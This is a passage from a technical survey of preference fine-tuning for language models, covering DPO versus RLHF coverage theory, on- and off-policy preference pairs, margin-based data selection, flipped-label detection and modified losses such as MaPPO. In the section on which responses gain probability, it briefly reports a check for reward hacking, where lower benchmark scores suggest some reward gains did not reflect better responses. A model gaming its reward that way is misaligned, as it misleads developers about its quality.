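On-policy pairs have the opposite weakness, because they rarely include answers the model is unlikely to write. In the four-answer example, only 2% of pairs sampled from the model contain D, even if D is the best answer. The pairs also go out of date, since every update changes what the model would write.

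### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the training pairs include the responses that the trained model may produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used two versions of coverage to compare DPO with online RLHF in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assumed that developers sample the pairs from the reference model, so a response is well covered if the reference model gives it enough probability.

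Global coverage requires a constant C such that, for every possible policy π, every prompt x and every response y,

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

Local coverage requires this only of policies whose average KL divergence from the reference model is at most ε. Its constant depends on ε and is never larger than the global constant.

In the four-answer example, the global constant is 100, because a model that always answers D gives it 100 times its prior probability. Within a KL divergence of 0.11, D's probability can reach at most about 0.085, so the local constant is only about 8.5.

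The global constant C is very large for long responses. The 200-token response from earlier has a likelihood of 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so C must be at least 2.5 × 10¹⁹.

### Why offline losses need broader coverage

Song and colleagues showed that DPO can fail badly even if it learns the rewards accurately on average over the reference model's responses. Suppose there are three possible responses and the reference model gives the third a probability of zero, so the pairs include only the first two. Suppose also that the implicit reward of each of these two is 0.1 too low. With β at 0.1, each has e⁻¹, or 37%, of its ideal probability, which leaves 63% for the third response. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, and so is the loss on the full objective. These errors don't change the DPO loss, because they are equal and cancel in the reward margin.

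A real language model gives every text some probability, so the divergence would be finite in practice. If the third response had a likelihood of 4 × 10⁻²⁰ instead of zero, the divergence would be about 28 and the penalty about 2.8. That penalty is still more than a model could gain if all rewards lay between −1 and 1.

If coverage is good enough, both methods have a guarantee. Their shortfall from the best possible policy is at most a fixed multiple of

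DPO: global constant × √(average squared reward error)

RLHF: local constant × √(average squared reward error)

Coverage is needed because the reward error is averaged over the reference model's responses, while the shortfall depends on the trained model's responses. If the trained model gives a response C times its prior probability, an error in that response's reward counts C times as much toward the shortfall as toward the average error. The usual argument that DPO and RLHF are equivalent avoids this problem by assuming that the reward is accurate for every response, which no finite dataset can ensure.

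RLHF can use the smaller constant because its policy cannot move far from the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference can raise the expected reward by at most 2R, so a policy that maximizes the objective has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, which would exclude the failed model, whose divergence is 28.

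This step depends on the reward model being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if a reward model could give the uncovered response an unlimited score. They defend the assumption by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward is the logarithm of a ratio and has no natural limit. RLHF's advantage in this analysis therefore comes from combining a bounded reward with a KL penalty on the model's own samples, and it requires no new preference labels.

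Even the local guarantee may be too weak to matter in practice. With a KL limit of 20, a response that the trained model gives half the time could be about e⁴⁰ times as likely as it was under the prior. The analysis also assumes that training finds the best policy for the learned reward, so it leaves out optimization.

Song and colleagues ran a more practical test by adding the missing KL penalty to DPO. Their hybrid preference optimization (also abbreviated HyPO, but unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method) keeps the DPO loss on a fixed set of pairs. It also penalizes the KL divergence, which it estimates from unlabelled responses sampled from the current model. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, three times with each method.

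| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, hybrid | KL, DPO | KL, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

The hybrid also raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score to 30.7, compared with 28.4 for DPO. Since the added samples had no labels, the improvement must have come from the penalty. The hybrid's summarization win rates were still below PPO's, so Song and colleagues suggest that the theory does not explain everything online training contributes.

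### Offline, semi-online and online training

Offline training uses a fixed set of pairs. Online training generates and labels new responses for every update. Semi-online training generates a large batch, uses it for several updates, and then generates another.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) was one of the early systematic comparisons. It classified methods by whether they sample responses from the current model and whether they explicitly lower the likelihood of some responses. PPO does both, DPO does only the second, and SFT on the chosen responses does neither. In tests on small artificial problems and on language models trained with AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, both features helped, and combining them helped more than using either alone.

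On-policy sampling helped even though it added no new human judgments. A reward model trained on the original pairs labelled the new samples. Sampling and lowering the probability of rejected responses were both especially useful when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model, because they moved probability faster than SFT could. Offline SFT could be enough when the best responses were already likely.

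Later work suggests that sampling does not have to be continuous. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) found that semi-online training matched fully online training and clearly beat offline training. The 2026 paper also cites a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues, in which neither coverage nor data quality alone explained the advantage of online methods.

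Tsai and colleagues studied a semi-online method that mixes the model's own responses with responses from GPT-4o. In each of three rounds, the model writes several answers to each prompt in a new set from UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o adds one answer of its own and rates them all. The model then trains on pairs whose ratings differ widely, along with some pairs from earlier rounds. The loss is ordinary DPO, with the model at the start of the round as the reference. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

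Removing GPT-4o's off-policy answers from the mixture lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points, and so did using only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer won. Varying the number of on-policy samples per prompt from one to seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points. The best results thus came from comparing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own and keeping whichever was better.

All these results come from single runs in 2024, and GPT-4o was both teacher and judge. Judges tend to favor models trained on their own output, which could exaggerate both the overall gain and the value of GPT-4o's answers. When a larger open model from the same family rated the responses instead, the gains were 62% as large for Llama and 82% as large for Mistral.

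The larger version of Apertus 1.5, described earlier, also needed training on other models' responses before online DPO.

### Which responses gain probability

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a condition that shows how the choice of responses affects each DPO update. For one response, it compares two averages over all the opponents that the response meets in the data:

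- the true chance of winning, which is the average probability that a rater prefers the response to its opponent
- the implied chance of winning, which is the average of σ(implicit reward of the response − implicit reward of the opponent)

A gradient step raises the response's probability if the true chance is higher than the implied one, and lowers it if the true chance is lower.

The reason is easy to see for a single pair of responses. Let p be the true chance that y wins and q the implied chance. With probability p, the rater chooses y and DPO pushes it up with strength β(1 − q). With probability 1 − p, the rater rejects y and DPO pushes it down with strength βq. On average, the push is

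β × [p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q] = β × (p − q)

Averaging over opponents gives the condition. The size of the update also depends on how often the response appears in the data.

At the start of ordinary DPO, every response has an implicit reward of zero, so the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Training therefore raises a response's likelihood if it wins more than half its comparisons. This condition does not depend directly on the response's prior likelihood, but in on-policy pairs, which the model wrote itself, the prior determines which other responses it is compared with.

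Suppose that 75% of raters prefer B to A in the four-answer example and 70% prefer C to B. If the model writes the pairs, B is compared with A about eight times as often as with C. Leaving D aside, B then wins 70% of its comparisons and gains probability. If the pairs come from a better model that writes C eight times as often as A, B wins only 35% and loses probability, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

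The theorem's formal statement says that a response absent from the data keeps its probability. The theorem holds exactly for logits if each response has its own logit, but not for probabilities, because they must add up to one. In the earlier "C over D" example, A and B both lost probability although neither was in the pair.

The proof also ignores how training on one response affects all the others. Kim and colleagues found that after a gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response gained probability and the rejected one lost some, as predicted. But after a step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses lost probability. They attribute the difference to similarities in meaning between responses to different prompts.

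One group of researchers concluded from their analysis that pairs should contain more high-quality responses. They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and the UltraFeedback dataset. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses from the model, scored these and the original chosen response with a reward model, and used the highest-scoring one as the new chosen response. They trained the model on the new pairs with DPO, then repeated the process with samples from the trained model. After two rounds, the model beat one trained on the original pairs in 58.6% of comparisons.

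Part of that gain probably came from the training schedule. Each round uses the latest model as the reference, which, as described earlier, acts like a smaller β. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the two-round model had a win rate of 54.1% against a model also trained with an updated reference but on the original pairs.

The same reward model selected the chosen responses and judged the comparisons. Kim and colleagues saw no consistent sign of reward hacking, but the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, was 68.6 after two rounds, compared with 76.2 for the model trained on the original pairs. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 61.6, compared with 64.0. These lower scores suggest that at least some of the extra reward did not reflect better responses.

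### Learning from weaker models

The delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues (2025) is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are weak. Cai and colleagues cite this work as evidence that pairs of responses from weaker models can improve a stronger one, which would suggest that on-policy pairs are not always best. The Olmo 3 developers used a similar idea to build their pairs.

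This is plausible because the DPO gradient subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's, so any flaw that affects both gradients equally cancels out. If the chosen program handles an empty list and the rejected one does not, the update can favor handling empty lists even if both programs are clumsy.

Learning from weaker models can work only if responses share parameters. Song and colleagues tested this in two small simulations. In the first, 100 possible responses shared 16 features, and the preference pairs covered 50 of the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, even though it was not in the data. In the second, 500 responses shared no parameters, and the pairs covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the remaining responses, whether good or bad. Learning from weaker models therefore depends on the influence between responses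 that Kim and colleagues left out of their theorem.

### Who should write the rejected response?

Cai and colleagues isolated the effect of who wrote the rejected response. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on about 76,000 programming problems with correct solutions by GPT-4o, then applied DPO using about 24,000 other problems. The chosen response was always another correct GPT-4o solution. The rejected response always failed at least one test, and only its author varied. The table gives the share of held-out problems solved, averaged over four sampled attempts at each.

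| Student | More SFT, no rejected responses | Best smaller author | Same-size model before SFT | Student after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 58.5% (0.5B) | 54.6% | 52.7% |
| 14B | 60.9% | 62.6% (3B) | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| 32B | 64.5% | 65.5% (7B) | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 67.5% (7B) | 65.9% | 65.1% |

The rejected responses in the last column are the closest to on-policy, because the model that DPO starts from wrote them. Every student did worse with them than with rejected responses from any other author. For the three smaller students, DPO with these responses was worse than further SFT on the chosen responses alone. In all 18 combinations with a smaller Qwen author, the student did better than with either same-size author. Sampling from the smaller authors took an estimated 0.9% to 50% of the compute needed to sample from the original same-size model.

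The advantage was less consistent in mathematics. The 72B student scored 91.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when trained with its own rejected responses. Rejected responses from three of the four smaller Qwen models led to slightly lower scores, between 91.5% and 91.7%.

Several experiments tested what makes a rejected response useful. The 14B student scored 62.6% when the rejected programs were written for the right problems. It scored 62.0% when they were written for other problems, and 61.7% when the tokens of those programs were also shuffled. Gibberish of the same length gave 60.9%, no better than further SFT. Much of the benefit therefore came from making typical features of the weaker model's code less likely, not specific mistakes.

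Cai and colleagues also varied likelihood while keeping the model that wrote the programs fixed. For each problem, they sampled eight incorrect programs and selected one with a low or high likelihood under the 14B student after SFT. They kept only problems where the selected programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. For programs written by the 1.5B model, choosing unlikely ones gave 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for likely ones. When the student wrote the programs, choosing unlikely ones also worked better than choosing at random.

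Despite the apparent conflict, this result may be consistent with the squeezing effect, because squeezing helps if the model's most likely output is usually right. The scores for greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token, fit this explanation. When the best smaller model wrote the rejected programs, the 7B student solved 60.5% of problems with greedy decoding and 58.5% with sampling. When the student wrote them itself, it solved 58.6% and 52.7%, respectively. Pushing down likely programs may have spread probability over worse alternatives, while pushing down unlikely ones may have left probability more concentrated. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

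### When off-policy pairs work

The conditions in these experiments favored off-policy pairs. Tests confirmed that every chosen program was correct and every rejected one was incorrect, so the labels were unusually reliable. SFT on GPT-4o's solutions had already made similar solutions likely, so DPO did not have to raise the likelihood of text the model would rarely produce. Tajwar and colleagues found that off-policy training is harder when the chosen responses are very unlikely.

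The quality of the chosen response may matter more than its source. Cai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pan and colleagues in which this quality often mattered more than the contrast within a pair or adding on-policy data. They also cite Li and Khashabi (2025), who found that the effect of mixing on-policy and off-policy pairs depended on the task.

The difference between the chosen and rejected responses also has to reflect quality. If a strong model always writes the chosen response and a weak model always writes the rejected one, training may teach superficial marks of authorship. *More Is Less* (2025) found that pairs built from several models' responses could teach such shortcuts in safety training. On-policy pairs avoid differences in authorship, but the similarity between the two responses can cause likelihood displacement, as in the refusal experiments.

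The best source may also differ for chosen and rejected responses. Kim and colleagues saw a modest gain when they replaced chosen responses with the model's own best samples, while Cai and colleagues got better results when a weaker model wrote the rejected responses. Neither group tested the two changes together.

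## Choosing pairs by the model's own likelihoods

Sometimes a model strongly favors the response that a labeller rejected. There are three common explanations, which lead to different advice.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What to do with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong and can learn from the pair | Training on such pairs improves the model more than training on others | Keep it, perhaps with extra weight |
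| The distinction is beyond the model's ability | Reversing the label does not help, and larger models can use more such pairs | Drop it for small models |
| The label is wrong | Reversing the label helps, and an independent judge sides with the model | Reverse or drop it |

Selection methods sort pairs by one of two margins. The reference margin is available before preference training begins. The reward margin is zero for every pair until training starts, so developers who want to select by it must first train a model on some of the data.

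### Margins before training

BALIGN, a method from the paper on the alignment tax by Kim and colleagues, needs no preference training to select pairs. The alignment tax is the general ability that a model loses during preference training. BALIGN uses the reference margin per token, written Δ here, to give each pair a risk score:

risk = α × max(0, −Δ) + (1 − α) × max(0, Δ)

The score is zero when the model assigns both responses the same per-token likelihood, and it grows as Δ moves away from zero. With α at 0.25, a positive margin counts three times as much as a negative one, so margins of +0.1 and −0.3 both give a risk of 0.075. Kim and colleagues argue that the model learns little from a pair with a large positive margin, because it already gives the preferred response the higher likelihood, while reversing a large negative margin requires big changes to the parameters.

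They sorted the HH-RLHF pairs into five equal groups by risk and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each. They measured general ability as the average score on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, coding and mathematics, and alignment as accuracy in ranking held-out pairs.

| Risk group | Loss of general ability (points) | Gain in ranking accuracy (points) |
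|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.08 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 3.33 |
| 5 (highest) | 3.48 | 1.75 |

The riskiest fifth of pairs did worst on both measures, which supports avoiding extreme margins. But ranking accuracy improved most in the middle group, so the safest pairs, those with margins closest to zero, were not the most useful. The first four groups differ by less than a point on each measure, and some of that difference may be due to chance.

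The experiment provides little evidence about pairs where the model strongly favors the rejected response, because positive margins count three times as much and the riskiest group therefore leans towards pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Kim and colleagues chose this weighting because they had observed more harm from positive margins. That observation doesn't fit well with the idea that the harm comes from overturning the model's prior. DPO gives all pairs equal starting weights, so it pushes just as hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

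The full method adds two other scores, for the difference in length between the responses and for how closely the pair's vocabulary resembles that of general tasks. It then keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total risk. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the Llama model trained with BALIGN lost 0.93 points of general ability and gained 10.82 points in ranking accuracy. With the full dataset, it lost 5.42 points and gained 8.67. With a random 5% of pairs, it lost 1.08 points and gained 7.00, so most of the protection here came from training on fewer pairs. On the helpfulness part, leaving the reference margin out of the risk score increased the loss of general ability from 0.86 to 1.27 points and cut the accuracy gain from 4.61 to 3.37.

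### Pairs that models learn late

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are beyond a model's ability and that training on them does harm. They define a pair's difficulty by its "learned step", the training step after which its reward margin stays above 0.4. With β at 0.01, as in their main experiments, the log-likelihood gap between the two responses has to grow by more than 40. They measured learned steps only on held-out pairs, so the order of the training data could not directly determine the result.

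Four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on ten subsets of UltraFeedback, learned 300 tracked pairs in much the same order in all 40 runs. A pair's difficulty is therefore not an accident of one run, but the stable order doesn't explain why some pairs are harder, since a wrong label would also make a pair slow to learn in every run.

Checking every pair after every step takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues use a substitute that takes less. They split the dataset in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and record each model's loss on the half it was not trained on. They do this three times with different splits and average the three losses for each pair. This average correlated with the average learned step at between 0.92 and 0.94 in each of the four models. Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the pairs with the lowest losses, usually half the dataset.

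On UltraFeedback, Selective DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from DPO's 15.1 to 27.1 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 18.2 to 24.9 for Llama 3 8B. The DPO scores came from the earlier SimPO paper, but Gao and colleagues also ran comparisons with the same training recipe on four models, and found that including the difficult half of the pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 points. Presenting the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

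To test whether wrong labels explained the harm from difficult pairs, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs. This rules out nearly all the labels being wrong, but many still could have been. If 30% of the difficult pairs had wrong labels, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong. Difficult pairs also did more harm in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain labelling errors, than in the smaller, cleaner dataset.

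Better evidence for a limit on ability comes from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. When Gao and colleagues added pairs in order from easy to difficult, the 3-billion-parameter model did best with 64% of the data and the 14-billion-parameter model with 81%. Larger models could apparently use more of the difficult pairs, although they might just be better at tolerating wrong labels.

### Large gaps or small gaps

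Selective DPO in effect chooses pairs with large reward margins, because a pair's DPO loss falls as its reward margin rises. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) explicitly recommend choosing such pairs, arguing that noise is less likely to have reversed their labels. To estimate the margins with little compute, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 random pairs and used it to score the whole dataset. They then trained new copies of the model, each on 2,000 pairs chosen in a different way, and had GPT-4 judge the results.

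| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Most positive reward margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative reward margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on the most negative pairs gave by far the worst results on all three datasets. Yet the training loss fell as quickly on these pairs as on the most positive ones, while the loss on pairs near zero stayed higher. If the negative pairs had been beyond the model's ability, it should have learned them slowly. They are probably difficult only in a mixed dataset, where most other pairs train the model in the opposite direction. On their own, they may be consistent enough with one another for the model to learn consistent but bad preferences. If so, a high held-out loss means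 that a label conflicts with the rest of the data, regardless of the model's ability.

On the Reddit summaries, choosing the pairs with the most positive margins also did worse than choosing at random, so agreement with a trained model does not always identify good pairs. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between these margins and those of a separate reward model. Their method, BeeS, converts a pair's two margins into probabilities that the label is right and combines them by Bayes' rule. Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5. BeeS reached 83.3% on the summaries, the best result there, and came close to the best on HH-RLHF.

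*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) gives the opposite advice, recommending pairs with small reward gaps because they produce stronger gradients and carry more information. The update weight does shrink as the reward margin grows, but it is even larger for a negative margin than for a small positive one, so developers cannot use gradient strength to tell a useful pair from a mislabeled one. If they then train a fresh copy of the reference model on the selected pairs, every pair starts with the same weight again.

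Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, set out to resolve a related conflict. Some earlier work recommended pairs with a large gap in a separate reward model's scores, and other work recommended pairs with a small gap in the language model's own implicit rewards. The same pair could be excellent by one standard and poor by the other. They combine the two:

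alignment potential = |reward model's gap| − |model's own gap|

The score is high when the gap between the two responses' rewards is large under the reward model but still small under the language model. Huang and colleagues calculate the language model's gap from SimPO's reward so that it has a usable value before training. This gap is then β times the reference margin per token, a quantity that BALIGN is also designed to keep small. Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 for the two models tested.

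Distinguishing the two margins resolves much of the conflict. A small reference margin means that the model doesn't strongly favour either response and has something to learn. A large reward margin on a held-out pair means that training on other pairs has moved the model towards this label, so the rest of the data supports it. A pair can have both, and such pairs may be the best to select. "Difficult" is also ambiguous, since *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* uses it for pairs with small gaps, while the pairs that Selective DPO removes include those with strongly negative gaps.

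### Finding flipped labels

The simplest way to look for wrong labels is to check whether the chosen response has a higher perplexity than the rejected one. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token, so this happens exactly when the per-token reference margin is negative. This test alone is nearly useless on HH-RLHF, because it would flag about half of the labels as wrong, given the per-token ranking accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured. More recent methods therefore examine margins during training.

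*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduced GAPO, which gives smaller update weights to pairs whose margins drop more easily. To measure this, GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin of a batch, then calculates how much each pair's margin, measured per token as in SimPO, has dropped. Cho and colleagues point out that a small margin alone could belong to either an informative pair or a noisy one, and they do not present GAPO as a detector of wrong labels.

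To see how GAPO weighted mislabeled pairs, they flipped 20% of the labels at random. At the end of training, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were ones with flipped labels, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. A low weight is a real but weak sign of a flipped label, since about 70% of the pairs in the lowest fifth had their original labels.

On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 35.7 with GAPO and 32.1 with SimPO when trained on the original labels. With 20% of the labels flipped, the scores fell to 27.8 and 25.1, a slightly larger drop for GAPO. GAPO's advantage in this test therefore seems to come mainly from something other than resistance to flipped labels, though GAPO was more clearly robust when Cho and colleagues measured a smaller model's reward accuracy.

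Reliability-weighted DPO tries to correct labels directly. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight w between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference, the method replaces it with

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At w = 0.5 the label has no effect, and at w = 0 the model trains on the reversed label. The method starts from a model trained with DPO, then alternates between updating each pair's w and training the model further. If the model ranks a pair the same way as the label, or the opposite way by only a small margin, w stays at exactly 1.

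In simulations where only clear-cut labels were flipped, the method flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. It performed much worse on a language model. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 10% to 30% of the labels on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The method flagged 30% to 31% of the flips and 11% to 13% of the other pairs, and at most half of its flags were correct, so it reduced the weight of suspicious pairs without reversing their labels.

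The trained models nevertheless did well. The table gives win rates, as judged by a reward model, against a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. PLC-DPO is an earlier method that gives some weight to the reversed label of every pair.

| Labels flipped | DPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
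| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO did just as well, although the share of its correction that fell on flipped pairs was no higher than chance. Evidently a method can limit the damage from flipped labels without identifying them. Both methods may work partly by keeping the model from fitting any label too closely, which would also explain why they beat DPO when no labels were flipped.

### Why flips on close calls are undetectable

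Luo and colleagues proved a limit that applies even to a perfect model of people's preferences. Suppose that the true reward gap d between two responses is known and that a label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best test calls a label flipped if it contradicts the majority of raters. It is wrong whenever the rater's real choice was the less popular response, so the lowest possible error rate is

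1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the share of raters in the minority. If 60% of raters prefer B to A, even the best test is wrong 40% of the time, because a flipped label looks the same as a genuine minority vote.

Flips are rarer than that in practice, so a contradiction is even less conclusive. Suppose that 20% of labels are flipped and that 75% of raters prefer B. If the recorded label favors A, the chance that it was flipped is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20), or 43%, so the rater more likely did prefer A. If 95% of raters prefer B, the chance of a flip rises to 83%.

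Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs with one label each requires reward gaps of around log n. For 20,000 pairs that is about 10, so raters would have to favor one response by roughly 20,000 to 1 on every pair.

The flipped labels that no test can find also do the least harm. By the formula for DPO's average push in the previous section, a pair that splits raters 60 to 40 starts with an average push of 0.1β towards the better response, and a pair that splits them 95 to 5 starts with 0.45β. Flipping a label reverses the push, so a flip on the 95-to-5 pair does 4.5 times as much damage as one on the 60-to-40 pair.

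### The corrections that filtering removes

A filter that keeps only pairs whose labels match the model's own ranking will remove labeling errors, but also correctly labeled pairs that the model ranks wrongly. In one labeling error reported by Huang and colleagues, a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above a correct one, while the language model favored the correct answer by 5.5. The formula for alignment potential uses the absolute values of these margins, so the pair scores 6.2 − 5.5, or 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. Without the absolute values, it would score 6.2 + 5.5, or 11.7, and look extremely valuable.

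The formula would give the same low score if the reward model had been right and the language model wrong, which could slow training. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with accurate rewards, training on the pairs where the model is furthest from its target takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. Their theorem uses a version of the score that is high when the model strongly contradicts the label. The practical formula scores those pairs low to protect against bad labels, which makes sense only if enough of the contradicted labels are wrong. When GPT-4 rechecked the selected pairs, it agreed with the labels more often when the formula used absolute values than when it didn't.

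Results for Selective DPO show the drawback more directly. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the Mistral model scored 30.4 after DPO on all the UltraFeedback pairs but only 14.5 after training on the easiest half. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to mathematical questions being common among the difficult pairs and to the model often giving correct answers in a conversational style that the test did not accept. Training on the easiest 60% instead of the easiest 50% brought the score back up to 28.6. The other three models also scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower with Selective DPO than with DPO. AlpacaEval 2 measured only the improvement in general conversation.

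The danger is greatest when the model's errors are systematic. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the chosen response the higher total log-likelihood in only 45% of the harmlessness test pairs that Kim and colleagues used, so requiring initial agreement would discard more than half of such data. Using a model trained on the same dataset does not fully solve the problem. If most labels favor longer answers, that model will tend to score the longer answer higher even when a careful label favors the short one, and the filter will strengthen the bias by removing those pairs. The filter could also remove a rare but important kind of request, because the model was trained on too few similar pairs to learn the right response.

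Training harder on pairs with a negative reference margin helped in the HyPO results described earlier, which suggests that many pairs are worth keeping even when the model initially disagrees with their labels. CHES filtering does not discard pairs because of such disagreement, since it selects them by how similarly the model represents the two responses, regardless of which one it favors. For methods that do rely on agreement, reducing a pair's weight is safer than deleting it, especially when half or more of the flags may be wrong. Developers could also have people relabel a few hundred of the pairs whose labels the model most strongly contradicts, to find out how many are errors before a filter removes the rest.

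## Training losses that take prior likelihoods into account

An alternative to filtering pairs out of the dataset before training is to keep them and change the loss, which alters how they affect the model. Most of the losses below are meant to address likelihood displacement. They correct for it using an outside reward model, the current likelihoods of the model being trained, fixed targets, or a reference model that changes during training.

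### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Write h⁺ for log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)], the growth in the chosen response's log-likelihood since training began, and h⁻ for the same quantity for the rejected response. The DPO loss is then −log σ(β(h⁺ − h⁻)). Several methods multiply the rejected term by a factor c between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(β × (h⁺ − c × h⁻))

If training treats c as a constant, the direction of the update is ∇ log π(y⁺) − c∇ log π(y⁻). Rearranging this gives

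c × [∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻)] + (1 − c) × ∇ log π(y⁺)

The first part is the DPO direction and the second is SFT on the chosen response, so the factor sets their relative weight.

The factor also makes the absolute likelihoods matter. If the log-likelihoods of both responses fall by 10, the DPO loss stays at 0.69. With c and β both at 0.1, the loss rises to 1.24, so training now discourages both likelihoods from falling together. But the loss no longer has an exact link to the posterior. The unknown term β log Z(x) cancels in DPO only because both responses have the same coefficient. With c below 1, (1 − c)β log Z(x) should remain, but these methods omit it.

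A small factor can also shrink the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. In the earlier example with "Yes", "No" and "Never", where a labeller prefers "No" to "Never", DPO moves the hidden embedding by +1, towards agreement. With the factor, the movement is −0.25 + 1.25c, so "No" gains probability only if c is below 0.2. At c = 0.1, "No" rises from 0.80 to 0.82, but "Never" rises proportionally more, from 0.05 to 0.06. With a one-number embedding, no value of c can raise both the probability of "No" and its margin over "Never". Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so the two aims conflict less often, but a higher chosen likelihood may still come with a smaller margin.

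### MaPPO: a factor from an outside reward model

*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets c to the gap Δ between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two responses, after rescaling the scores so that Δ lies between 0 and 1. The loss is ordinary DPO when Δ is 1, but training hardly lowers the likelihood of the rejected response when the two scores are about equal.

They derive this as maximum a posteriori estimation, which maximizes the likelihood of the data multiplied by a prior. With r⁺ and r⁻ for the implicit rewards, the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the label is exp(r⁺) / [exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻)], and their prior is

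[exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻)] / [exp(r⁺) + exp(Δ × r⁻)]

The numerator of the prior cancels the denominator of the likelihood, which leaves σ(r⁺ − Δ × r⁻), as the loss requires.

The algebra is correct, but the fraction is an odd prior. In the paper, it is meant to lie between 0 and 1, but when Δ is below 1, it does so only if r⁻ is negative. For example, it is 1.82 when r⁺ = 0, r⁻ = 1 and Δ = 0.04. It also depends on which response the label favors, whereas a prior should describe what one believes before seeing the label. Finally, a mild prior on rewards would stop unanimous labels from pushing the margin up without limit, but this fraction does not. For any Δ above 0, the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the rejected response's likelihood falls, so it has no minimum at a finite margin.

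MaPPO's prior knowledge is also unrelated to the model's own prior likelihoods, which enter the loss only through π_ref, as in DPO. In the experiments, a reward model scored eight responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed the pair. The same scores supplied Δ. MaPPO therefore uses the size of the gap between the two scores, while DPO uses only which response scored higher.

The measurements on held-out pairs are consistent with the intended mechanism. The table gives the average change in log-likelihood per token after training and the share of chosen responses that became less likely.

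| Reward gap | Method | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen responses that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | DPO | −0.183 | −0.435 | 78.2% |
| 0 to 0.1 | MaPPO | +0.030 | −0.076 | 23.0% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | DPO | −0.156 | −0.503 | 57.0% |
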